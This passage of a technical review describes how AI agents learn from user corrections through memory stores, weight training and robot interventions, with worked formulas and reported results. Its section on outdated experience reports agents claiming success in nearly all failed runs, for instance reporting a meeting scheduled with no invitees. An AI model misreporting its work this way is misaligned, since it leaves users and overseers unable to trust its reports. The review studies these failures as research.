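The feedback in the banking test was also perfect. The verdicts were always right, and each correction listed every action the agent should have taken, which is far more than most people type when something goes wrong. Tests with deliberate errors suggest that the design of the store affects how much harm wrong feedback does. *LiSA* (2026) studied systems that learn safety rules from users' reports. Among the existing methods, one that drew broad lessons did best when the reports were correct, but it got much worse when some were wrong, because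 a single false report could affect many later decisions. A system that retrieved individual cases got less worse, but it was also less able to apply what it had learned to other situations. LiSA's own method waits for more evidence before using a broad rule, and it kept most of its gains when some reports were wrong. In an accounts department, the clerk might therefore have to make the same correction more than once.

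*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) reports a gentler decline for its own memory system. The system still beat the strongest alternative when the researchers reversed 10% of the feedback scores, and it got gradually worse at 20%.

Tablan and colleagues ran each version only once, so their margins of error don't show how much the results vary between runs. They used simulated customers, and they have an interest in showing that Spark works. They have released their data and test software, so others can check the results.

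### Learning one person's preferences

Some lessons apply to only one person. One manager may want a summary of overdue invoices on Monday, while another wants every invoice as it falls due. At Meta, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) tested a way to learn such preferences using a separate memory for each user (*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*).

The agent works in a three-step loop. Before acting, it searches its notes and asks a question if the request is unclear. It then acts on the notes and the answer. Afterwards, the user corrects it if the result was wrong. For example, a user called Kate asks for her favourite drink, and the agent asks which one she means and saves "Coke". The next day it brings her Coke when she is sleepy, and she explains that she prefers tea at those times. When her taste later changes to coffee, the agent still brings tea and she has to correct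 it again.

A language model first decides whether an answer or a correction contains anything worth remembering and, if so, reduces it to a short note. The software then looks for the most similar note already saved for the user. If the two are similar enough, the model merges them into a single note that replaces the old one. If not, the software saves the new note separately.

Questions and corrections deal with different mistakes. An agent that knows nothing about Kate's tastes can ask. An agent that wrongly believes it knows will see no reason to ask, so only a correction can put it right. Liang and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, the expected number of mistakes is at most

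K + γTm⁻ᵏ

Here T is the number of tasks, γ is the share of them that are unclear, and K is the number of times the user's preferences change. The agent asks up to k questions about each unclear task, and each answer cuts the probability of the remaining wrong possibilities by a factor of m. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks, 20% of them are unclear, and preferences change three times. With one question per unclear task and m = 4, the limit is 3 + 200/4 = 53 mistakes. A second question per unclear task lowers the limit to 3 + 200/16 = 15.5. The calculation assumes that users always answer truthfully and that one correction after each change is enough.

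The experiments used simulated users with unusual tastes. In one test, the agent chose objects or places for them in simulated homes and offices, and in the other it chose products. After a learning period, the researchers tested the agent on new requests without any feedback. They then changed the users' preferences, let the agent learn again and gave it a second test. These are the percentages of correct choices:

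| Agent | Objects, original preferences | Objects, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Questions and corrections | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

Most of the benefit came from corrections. Questions added only a few points in these tests, but they prevented many early mistakes during learning. After users' preferences changed, the agent that could only ask questions did worse in the object test than an agent with no memory. Its notes listed their old preferences as certain, so it rarely asked.

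The agent could ask only one question per task, which made the shopping test harder because each product had several features that mattered. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot handle users who give mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

### When old lessons stop being true

The same problem arises when software changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a calendar, a task list and a mail program. In one test, an agent scheduled a meeting and put the participants in a field called "attendees". The researchers then renamed the field "guests". The agent used the old name for its next meeting. The calendar accepted the request but ignored the unknown field, and the agent reported that it had scheduled the meeting even though nobody had been invited.

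In tests where the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, agents with up-to-date experience succeeded every time, and those without experience 63% of the time. Agents with outdated experience succeeded 23% of the time. Even when they could see the new field name in the tool's description, they succeeded only 49% of the time. Agents with experience looked at the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs. When the documentation was complete, they reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs.

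Announcing that the software had changed barely helped. Checking the saved result helped but more than doubled the number of calls to the model. An accounts department that changed its freight code would face a similar problem, because the software might still accept entries made under the old rule.

### When the agent keeps rewriting its notes

Lessons can get worse even if the agent's environment stays the same. Many memory systems have a language model combine new experience with existing notes after every task. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this on puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in one set. The researchers then had it update its notes after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds, it solved about 53% of the same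 puzzles. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, its score stayed at 100%.

Zhang and colleagues found that the model combined lessons from unrelated puzzles and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. In the same way, the agent in the accounts department could turn "the packaging supplier may charge up to $50 for delivery" into "small delivery charges are fine". When the model saw only a narrow range of puzzles, its notes also became too specific to help with slight variations.

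The researchers then compared several ways of updating the notes:

| Way of updating | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes after each puzzle | 43.2% |
| Add notes while seeing the old ones, but never change them | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but never rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Stronger models had the same problem when they managed their own memory. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48% after 400 steps. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% to 80%, then fell to 68%. Keeping the original records was the best simple policy, but Zhang and colleagues accept that this can't continue forever, because the records keep growing.

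The merging step in Liang and colleagues' method may carry the same risk, because it also replaces old notes with new versions. Spark's two-branch rules carry less of this risk because each action must stay word for word. Spark can also combine related lessons automatically. Its agents showed no lasting decline over 388 conversations, although Mistral with corrections fell from 18 passes in the second trial to 16 in the third.

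### When the store grows

Keeping everything creates a different problem, because the agent has to find the right entry among more and more similar ones. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, measured this in ten memory systems over simulated histories of at least 50 sessions. They distinguish the loss of facts from a store, confusion between similar entries, failure to use updated facts, and damage from maintenance. These are some of their results after 50 sessions, with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna as the model:

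| Type of store | Facts lost from the store | Drop in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all original passages | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| Keeps a running summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| Repeatedly consolidates its notes | 97% | 17 points | 4% |

The store that kept everything lost no facts, but the agent often found the wrong entry or an old version. The store that consolidated its notes tracked changes well but lost nearly all the other facts. The accounts department might have to choose between an agent that keeps both the old and new delivery limits and one that keeps the new limit but has lost the supplier's other terms. When agents found the wrong entry, they usually gave a confident wrong answer, so users would have had little warning.

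*Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) found that a measure of similarity between entries did not predict this decline, although entries becoming too alike seems a natural explanation for it.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the model that maintained the store partway through. In the worst case, a store that rewrites its notes lost a further 64% of its facts after a switch between two versions of Claude Haiku. Stores that kept original passages lost none. Tablan and colleagues' stores still worked after a change of model, but the new model could only read them. A company that changes models should therefore be more careful about letting the new model rewrite old notes than about letting it read them.

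### Keeping lessons tied to their source

One remedy is to keep the original episode and link each lesson to it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had passed three times without memory. A language model judged that 52% of these failures came from a lesson the agent had followed. In 70 cases the lesson was wrong, and in 41 it was right but didn't apply. In the rest, the agent misused a valid lesson or overlooked a better one.

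The WikiTrace system lets the agent open the original record when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed task. In the delivery-included case, the agent could see that the clerk had approved a charge on an order that didn't mention delivery. Across eight sets of tests, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with lessons alone and 90.2 with lessons linked to their sources. On tasks that the agent could normally pass without memory, the links also cut the failure rate from 6.5% to 4.5%. Some of these failures would have happened anyway, since the agent failed 9.7% of the same tasks when the researchers reran it without memory.

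Links also make it easier to find other entries that came from a bad lesson. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that these entries can remain after someone deletes the original.

Another remedy is to have people approve lessons before agents use them. *AskALCF* (2026) describes a support system for supercomputer users in which experts review failures and propose changes to its rules, instructions or documents. The team tests each proposal before it takes effect. In the banking test, however, nobody reviewed Spark's store. With review, the clerk could have added "unless delivery is included in the price" before the rule caused a mistake, but would also have had a second queue to check.

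## Learning by changing the model's weights

A company that can train its own model can use the clerk's correction to adjust the weights instead of saving a note. The agent then doesn't have to find the right note before each task, and its input doesn't get longer with every lesson. But the clerk can't read the weights to check what the agent has learned about the packaging supplier.

### Training on corrected examples

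The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning applied to a language model. For the held invoice, the training example would pair the invoice and the purchase order with the clerk's version of the entry.

This method ignores what the agent did wrong. The clerk's version shows that approving was right, but the training example leaves out the hold that the clerk rejected. The method also can't use a bare "wrong", because that gives the model nothing to copy. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) notes that training directly on edited text can give poor results, and suggests also using the user's preference for the new version over the old one. Preference training makes the edited version more likely relative to the original. The two versions of the invoice entry differ only in the status and the freight line, so the training focuses on what the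 clerk changed.

### Rewards and hints from live reactions

Reinforcement learning can also use reactions that don't contain a finished answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, describe a system, first published in March 2026, that trains a personal assistant while people use it. The assistant runs on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. In the accounts department, the system would work like this:

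1. The clerk's computer sends a request to a server that runs the model. The agent puts the invoice on hold, and the server records its response.
2. The clerk replies, "This shouldn't be on hold. Approve it and book the delivery to freight."
3. A judge model reads the response and the reply, then scores the response as +1, −1 or 0. The system can ask it several times and take the majority vote. In this case the score is −1.
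4. The judge also decides whether the reply shows how the response should have been different. If it does, the judge writes a hint of one to three sentences. A reply such as "thanks, looks good" earns a score but produces no hint.
5. The server adds the hint to the original request and gives both to the same model, which now acts as a teacher. The teacher doesn't write a new response. It calculates how likely each word of the original response is, given the hint, and how likely the main alternatives are.
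6. After collecting 16 samples, the server adjusts the weights, so that the model without the hint behaves more like the model with it. The clerk can keep working during the update.

OpenClaw-RL gives its judge looser instructions than the Qwen Team's labelling rules. The judge may give +1 when the user moves on, and it counts any request for a change as negative, whereas the Qwen Team treated a move to a new task or a change of mind as neutral. Under OpenClaw-RL's instructions, a clerk who typed "next batch" without checking the last one might reward the agent for its mistakes.

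The system trains the model by reducing a loss that combines the score and the hint. For each word or word fragment i in the response, the loss is

Lᵢ = w₁ × Lᵢ(score) + w₂ × Lᵢ(hint)

Wang and colleagues set both w₁ and w₂ to 1. The first term makes every word of a response more likely after a +1 and less likely after a −1, so a −1 discourages the supplier's name, which was correct, as well as the word "hold". The second term can treat each word differently, but it is zero when the judge finds no hint.

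At each position, the hint term considers the model's four most likely words. It gives each word v an advantage, a number that is positive if the word should become more likely and negative if it should become less likely:

Aᵥ = wᵥ × clip(log p(v with hint) − log p(v without hint), −1, 1)

Here wᵥ is the word's probability without the hint, rescaled so that the four values add up to 1. The clip function replaces anything below −1 with −1 and anything above 1 with 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model is choosing between just two words:

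| Word | Without hint | With hint | Log difference | After clipping | wᵥ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 | −1.00 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| approve | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Another clip limits how far one update should change each probability. If ρᵥ is a word's new probability divided by its old one, the hint term is

L(hint) = Σ max(−Aᵥρᵥ, −Aᵥ clip(ρᵥ, 0.8, 1.28))

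Making "approve" more likely reduces this loss only until ρ reaches 1.28, at a probability of 0.384. Making "hold" less likely reduces it only until ρ reaches 0.8, at a probability of 0.48. After one update the agent would probably still choose "hold", so it would need more samples of this kind before its behaviour changed.

The limits matter because a hint can greatly change the probability of some words, and a few such words could dominate an update. In a test with tool use, the model's responses kept getting longer during training. By the end, half of them hit the length limit without the clip on the log difference, compared with a fifth with it.

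### How quickly the assistant adapted

Wang and colleagues tested the system on school maths problems, with language models playing three users. A student wanted answers that didn't look as though an AI had written them, a teaching assistant wanted detailed marking, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them mentioned these preferences in the opening message. The researchers counted the sessions until the agent's first response suited the user three times in a row:

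| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (memory store) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (memory store) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

When each user had a separate model, training the weights was no faster than keeping notes. For the student it was slower, taking 19.2 sessions compared with 13.4 for Mem0. It was faster only when the three users shared a model, which Wang and colleagues suspect is because the three preferences are related. The preferences also never conflict, because each user has a different kind of task. A harder test would be two clerks with opposite rules for the same supplier.

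The preferences were also easy to detect. The marking counted as detailed if it was at least 100 tokens (words or word fragments) long, and the comments counted as friendly if they contained phrases such as "well done!" The agent's success at learning a tone does not show that it could learn a $50 limit and which supplier the limit applies to.

The quality of the hint made a large difference. The judge wrote three candidate hints, and the system chose the one whose teacher assigned word probabilities closest to the model's. In a test with a larger model, this method took 12.5 sessions. Choosing a hint at random took 16.1, slightly more than using no hints.

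### Why one attempt is hard to learn from

Suppose the clerk gives the agent's month-end reconciliation a score of 0.5 out of 1. That score alone isn't enough to tell whether training should encourage or discourage what the agent did. Training should encourage it if the agent usually gets 0.2 on such work, but discourage it if the agent usually gets 0.8.

The usual solution is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model tries the same task several times, and training encourages the attempts that score above the group's average. A working assistant makes only one attempt, so OpenClaw-RL uses the judge's score without comparing it to anything. Developers could train another model to predict the usual score, but Tan and colleagues point out that this second model needs its own training and careful configuration, which adds to the burden on a company that runs its own system.

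Even a perfect comparison would not remove what they call an exploration bottleneck. If the agent always reconciles accounts in the same inefficient way, judging the result can't reinforce a better method the agent has never tried.

### Extra attempts in copies of the workspace

Tan and colleagues' method, Self-Rewarded Exploration (November 2026), creates the missing comparison without asking the user for more feedback. The software saves a copy of the files before the agent starts. The agent does the task once, and the user gives the result a score and a comment. Later, when the server is free, the agent tries the same task seven more times in separate copies of the files. It doesn't see the user's feedback during these attempts, which can't affect the real accounts.

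A frozen copy of the original model uses the task, the first attempt and the user's reaction to write a rubric, a list of things that a good result must contain. For the reconciliation, the rubric might require the agent to list unmatched payments, because the clerk complained that they were missing. The frozen model then scores each extra attempt three times against the rubric and takes the median. Freezing this model prevents the scoring standard from changing during training.

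The software compares each score rₖ with the group's mean r̄ and divides by the standard deviation s:

Aₖ = (rₖ − r̄) / s

In practice, a tiny number added to s prevents division by zero. Suppose the seven attempts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.185:

| Score | Difference from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.62 |
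| 0.4 (twice) | −0.1 | −0.54 |
| 0.5 (twice) | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.62 |

Training makes the last two attempts more likely and the first three less likely. If the model had scored every attempt 0.1 too high, the mean would also have been 0.1 too high, and the advantages would have been the same.

This is also why the group leaves out the original attempt, which the user scored. The model tends to give higher scores than the user. If its seven scores average 0.5 but are 0.1 too high, the true average is 0.4. An original attempt that the user scored at 0.45 is better than that, but it would fall below the model's average. In a check on 100 tasks, 54 of the original attempts were clearly above average, and mixing the two kinds of score would have made 29 of them look worse than average.

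Errors that differ between attempts are more harmful, because they can make a bad attempt look like the best one. Tan and colleagues prove that choosing among K attempts gives a better expected result than making one attempt if

C₁ − C_K > 2ε

Here C_K is the average gap between the best possible result and the best of K attempts, and ε is the largest scoring error after removing any upward bias common to all attempts. The left side is the agent's gain from having more attempts to choose from. The right side is the most that scoring errors can reduce the result. Even if the model scores the best attempt ε too low and a worse one ε too high, it can prefer the worse one only when the true difference between them is at most 2ε.

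In the check on 100 tasks, an average attempt earned about 30 points out of 100 and the best of seven about 60. On these averages, the condition would hold if no scoring error exceeded 15 points. The attempts with the highest self-assigned scores earned 50.2 points when the rubric used the feedback and 44.1 when it didn't, so scoring errors lost some of the possible gain, but far from all of it. The proof covers choosing one attempt, whereas training uses all seven. A related proof limits how far scoring errors can distort the update, but only for a simplified form without the division by s and the clipping.

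### Weight training and memory on the same tasks

Tan and colleagues compared the methods on DEAL, a collection of file-based tasks that agents receive one after another. DEAL has one stream of 1,800 AI research tasks, such as checking a paper's claims against its code, and another of 2,000 office tasks. A language model with a hidden marking scheme played the user and gave feedback once per task. The main tests used Gemma4-E4B, a small model that companies can run themselves.

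The "gain" columns show J, the average improvement over a frozen copy during the stream. The "new tasks" columns show the final agent's score on 200 tasks that it had not seen before. All results are in points out of 100:

| Method | Research, gain | Research, new tasks | Office, gain | Office, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen agent | 0.0 | 21.3 | 0.0 | 40.2 |
| EvoSkill (memory of skills) | −1.1 | 26.9 | −6.5 | 40.9 |
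| CASCADE (memory of past cases) | +2.5 | 24.9 | +0.9 | 45.6 |
| REINFORCE++ (weights, one attempt) | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| Self-Rewarded Exploration (weights, seven extra attempts) | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

On the research tasks, both forms of weight training did much better than both forms of memory. Results on the office tasks were less clear. Training on single attempts did slightly worse there than not learning, and on new tasks it did worse than remembering past cases. Self-Rewarded Exploration scored only 1.2 points higher than remembering past cases. EvoSkill lost the most during the office stream, and Tan and colleagues attribute such losses to stored guidance that didn't fit the current task.

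Self-Rewarded Exploration's lead depended on combining many extra attempts per task with the user's reaction. With three extra attempts, it scored 33.9 on new research tasks, and with five it scored 36.5, both lower than training on single attempts. With seven but no user feedback in the rubric, it scored 37.4. The full method took 24 hours on eight processors to work through the research stream, compared with 18 hours for single attempts.

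Improvement was also slow to appear. The score on new tasks rose only from 21.3 to 21.9 after the first 100 research tasks, then reached 28.1 after 200 and 32.6 after 300. An agent in a small accounts department might need weeks of feedback before the clerk noticed any difference.

### Missing and misleading feedback

The researchers then made the feedback worse for 320 research tasks. They withheld it on half of the tasks, removed the comments but kept the scores, or replaced some comments with misleading ones. The agent improved in every case, but the gain from the user's feedback nearly disappeared in the hardest ones:

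| Feedback | Score on new research tasks |
|---|---|
| No training | 21.3 |
| Extra attempts without any user feedback | 28.2 |
| Misleading comments on 80% of tasks | 29.0 |
| Scores without comments | 29.1 |

The misleading comments left the user's score unchanged, so these tests don't cover a user whose ratings are also wrong.

The agent was partly protected from mistaken feedback because the rubric also reflected the original task. In one case, the user wrongly asked for a report instead of a spreadsheet and supplied an invented figure, but the rubric still required the spreadsheet and the correct figures. In another, the user told the agent to reverse the ranking order specified in the task, and the rubric included the reversed order. The clerk's correction about delivery charges may look similar to these instructions because it adds a rule that isn't in the original task, so a system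 that always followed the task over the user could not learn it.

### Why larger models may behave differently

These results don't settle whether changing a model's weights works better than giving it a memory, because small models may be bad at using memory. In a separate test, Tan and colleagues gave skill files to Qwen3.5-9B, another small model, and to GLM-5.2, a much stronger one. When given files it had written itself, Qwen opened them in 0.04% of tasks, and its score rose only from 56.0 to 57.1. GLM opened its own files in 80% of tasks, and its score rose from 81.1 to 87.5.

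Better files didn't solve the problem. When GLM wrote the skills for Qwen, Qwen still opened them in only 0.51% of tasks and scored 56.8. When both models received the same skill, GLM averaged 91.4 and Qwen 63.0 on the 83 tasks that both completed. A company using a large model may therefore get much more from a memory store than the DEAL results suggest. Tablan and colleagues' banking test also supports this, since Claude Sonnet 5 gained about 15 percentage points from stored corrections.

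Self-Rewarded Exploration also did best with Qwen3.5-9B, but Tan and colleagues did not test weight training on a model as strong as GLM.

### Training overnight

GRPO gives a model nothing to learn from when every attempt gets the same score, because each advantage is then zero. This often happens when a small model fails every attempt at a difficult task. *Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a stronger model repair the day's work while the user is away.

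The stronger model rewrites complete attempts, and the software runs each corrected version in a fresh copy of the environment so that the training example contains real tool results. If an action fails, the model revises the attempt and tries again. The agent then trains on the versions that pass the checks, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

In the next stage, the agent makes new attempts at the day's tasks. The stronger model looks for the earliest faulty step in each attempt and replaces only that step. The agent completes the rest itself, so it practises finishing the job from a position it could have reached. For example, if the agent opened the wrong purchase order for an invoice, the stronger model would open the right one and the agent would then match the two.

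The software then compares the originals with the repaired versions. Suppose two originals fail and score 0, while both repaired versions succeed and score 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage is −1 for each original and +1 for each repaired version. Without the repairs, all the advantages would have been zero.

The test involved one invented user, the founder of a start-up, and simulated services such as email and calendars. The agents trained on 20 kinds of task over three days. Each score multiplied the share of the task completed, an efficiency measure and the share of the user's preferences followed. An agent that completed 80% of a task with 90% efficiency and followed two of three preferences would get 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.67, or about 48 points out of 100. These are the overall averages after three days:

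| Method | 4-billion-parameter model | 9-billion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank (memory) | 20.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 |
| MemEvolve (memory) | 20.6 | 30.1 | 13.8 |
| OpenClaw-RL (scores only) | 21.8 | 31.6 | 13.7 |
| Sleep-Time Training | 40.8 | 41.0 | 21.0 |

Both stages helped the smallest model, which scored 24.3 with corrected examples alone and 23.7 with repaired attempts alone. On kinds of tasks not seen in training, the full method scored 26.4, compared with 12.8 for the best alternative. The full method scored 39.3 overall when the requests no longer mentioned any preferences. Training took about an hour and a half per night on eight processors.

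However, the comparison favours Sleep-Time Training in two ways. Its agent trained on solutions and repairs written by GPT-5.6-Luna, a stronger model, whereas the other methods used that model only to judge attempts or manage memory. The tested version of OpenClaw-RL also had no hints, and its scores came from tool results instead of users' replies.

The results provide little evidence about learning from corrections, because no user reacted to the agent's work. During training, each request included one explicit preference, such as leaving an email as a draft. An accounts department could include the clerk's corrections in the overnight repairs, but the experiment did not test this.

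### Training behind a chat interface

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a service that companies could add to an existing agent by changing one line of code. The agent sends its requests to the service as it would to any chat model. The service answers them, stores the conversations and trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, in the background. It reloads the adapter as the agent works and leaves the main model unchanged.

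Because each situation occurs only once, the service uses every stored conversation in several updates. This makes better use of scarce data, but the conversations gradually become outdated as updates change the model that produced them. With one training method, keeping conversations for up to 25 updates improved results, but keeping them for 50 caused training to collapse. Cursor Tab avoids this problem because it has enough users to train on fresh reactions.

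Fallah and colleagues tested the service on 100 situations in which another model tried to make an agent break complicated rules. An automatic check, not a person, decided whether the agent had followed them. The researchers divided the situations into five batches and saved the model after each one. "Later batches" in this table is the average success on batches the agent had not yet reached. "Forgetting" is how far success on earlier batches had fallen from its best level by the end:

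| Method | Later batches | Forgetting (points) | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Earlier examples in the input | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

PPO and REINFORCE++ train on scores. Self-distillation gives the model written feedback and uses the model as its own teacher, much as OpenClaw-RL does with hints. Self-distillation was by far the best method here, although hints alone were the slowest method in Wang and colleagues' test. In Tan and colleagues' research tasks, a version of self-distillation scored 26.1, compared with 37.0 for training on single scores.

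The type of work may explain the difference. Fallah and colleagues' test used conversations with a clear set of rules. The DEAL tasks require a long series of actions with files and tools, and the teacher scores one word at a time, which doesn't account for how a different word would have changed what followed. A company therefore can't assume that the best method in one test will suit its own agent.

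The test also doesn't show that training the weights works better than using a well-designed memory store. The version without weight training received earlier examples in its input, but no written lessons like those in Spark.

### What happens to old abilities

The CLaaS figures measure forgetting within one kind of work. An agent could also lose unrelated abilities, such as answering general questions. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Across models from the Llama and Qwen families, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and did at least as well on the new task. The researchers traced the difference to on-policy data, which consists of responses the model already sometimes gives. Training can strengthen these responses without changing much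 else. A person's corrected answer, by contrast, may be unlike anything the model would have written.

*RL's Razor* (2025) describes a way to predict forgetting. The researchers trained dozens of language models and simulated robots on new tasks, then tested them on unrelated ones. Models forgot more when training had moved their behaviour further from the original model's. They measured this distance with KL divergence, which for two sets of probabilities p and q is

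KL = Σ p log(p / q)

Suppose the original model gives "approve" a probability of 0.3 and "hold" 0.7 for a certain kind of invoice. If training changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.18. If it changes them to 0.95 and 0.05, the divergence is about 1.50. Both trained models would usually approve the invoice, but the first is much closer to the original, so it should forget less.

Tan and colleagues checked for this kind of damage with seven tests of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and instruction following. The average score was 52.9 before training. After Self-Rewarded Exploration, it was 55.2 for the agent trained on research tasks and 52.9 for the one trained on office tasks. Although the office agent's average was unchanged, its score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 48.3 to 45.8, and its score on hard science questions rose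 from 55.1 to 56.1. These differences are small enough that they may be due to chance.

With Liu and colleagues' overnight training, the smallest model kept most of what it learned, even though mixing supervised and reinforcement learning might be expected to cause more forgetting. After the third night, it scored 45.4 on the first day's tasks, 48.4 on the second day's and 50.6 on the third day's. The researchers reduced the amount of supervised training each night to avoid overwriting earlier habits. But they tested only assistant tasks over four days, so the effects on other abilities, or after a year of nightly updates, remain unknown.

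Another protection is to mix old data with the new. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* found that this made learning more stable and prevented forgetting when models from the Llama family learned one language after another. The training used 100 billion tokens of text per language, far more than an office would use. The accounts department could do the same on a smaller scale by including invoices from its old suppliers whenever it trained the agent on a new one.

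### Choosing between weights and a memory store

Besides accuracy, the choice depends on how easily people can correct what the agent has learned. The clerk can read a saved rule, correct the limit or delete it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) explains that information in a model's weights is hard to find, hard to remove and expensive to update, which is why most deployed agents store it outside the model. *Always-On Agents* (2026) adds that fast weight updates leave no record of which experience caused a change, and no way to detect that someone has deliberately taught the agent something harmful.

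Tablan and colleagues found that a memory store is also easier to move to a new model. Changes to one model's weights don't generally carry over to another, so a company that replaced its model would have to train the new one on the original feedback, assuming it had kept that feedback.

On the other hand, a store can fail at any step between saving a lesson and using it. Qwen, for example, did not open its skill files. A store also adds text to every request, and Wang and colleagues argue that this makes weight training more sustainable in the long run.

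*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) suggests using weights for knowledge and skills that are stable, well tested and often needed, and a memory store for information that people must be able to inspect. The accounts department could train the agent to match invoices to purchase orders, which it does all day, and keep the packaging supplier's $50 limit in a note, because the next contract may change it.

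Systems that store lessons in both notes and weights need a rule for when the two conflict. Suppose the agent has trained on hundreds of approved delivery charges, and the supplier then agrees to a $30 limit. The clerk updates the note, but the weights still make the agent likely to approve a $42 charge. The survey lists how to resolve such conflicts as an open design question, along with when a lesson should move from one place to the other and where the company should undo it if it turns out to be wrong.

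## Robots that learn when a person takes over

A person watching a robot often has to correct it while it is still moving, because a broken part can't be undone afterwards the way an error on an invoice can. The person takes control, gets the robot through the difficult moment and hands control back. Robotics papers usually call this an intervention. It leaves a recording of what the robot did, when the person stepped in and what the person did instead.

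### Why demonstrations are not enough

Suppose a robot arm learns to fit gears onto shafts by copying fifty demonstrations, in which a person always lowers the gear straight down. At work, the arm comes in slightly too far left, and the gear catches on the shaft and tilts. None of the demonstrations includes a tilted gear, so the robot's next movement is more likely to be wrong, which may leave it in an even less familiar position.

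Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in the task and ε the chance of a wrong action in the situations that the expert reaches. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the expected total cost J has the limit

J(robot) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The square appears because the robot can make a mistake at any of the T steps and, in the worst case, each mistake spoils all the steps after it.

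The limit is lower if ε is the error rate in the situations that the robot itself reaches:

J(robot) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the cost is simply the number of actions that differ from the expert's, u is at most 1. With an error rate of 1%, the expected numbers of mistakes are:

| Steps | Limit for plain imitation | Kääriäinen's example | Limit with the robot's own situations, u = 1 |
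|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.25 | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 25 | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 28.7 | 1 |

At 100 steps, the limit for plain imitation allows a mistake at every step. The middle column shows a less extreme case, which Ross and colleagues take from the computer scientist Matti Kääriäinen. A program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. It is right 99% of the time when the previous item is correct, but in use it has only its own previous answer to go on. The expected number of mistakes is

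T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹] / 4ε + 1/2

For 100 steps, this is 50 − 21.75 + 0.5, or about 29. Doubling the length from 50 to 100 steps triples the number of mistakes.

The last column depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the robot is 99% accurate even in the unusual situations its own mistakes create, which is harder than being 99% accurate in the situations the expert encounters. The second is that mistakes are easy to recover from. If a tilted gear can fall and roll out of reach, one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task. Then u may be as large as T, and the second limit is no better than the first.

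### Labelling the robot's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects training data from the situations that the robot reaches:

1. An expert does the task, and the robot trains on the recording.
2. The robot does the task with its new policy, and the software records each situation it reaches.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of these situations.
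4. The software adds them to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat. At the end, the developers keep the policy that does best on separate test data.

After a few rounds, the collection contains tilted gears and the movements that straighten them. Ross and colleagues prove that if the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT, at least one of the policies comes within uTε, plus a constant, of the expert. Here ε is the lowest average error that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve on the situations from all rounds. The proof also assumes unlimited data in each round and a bowl-shaped training loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

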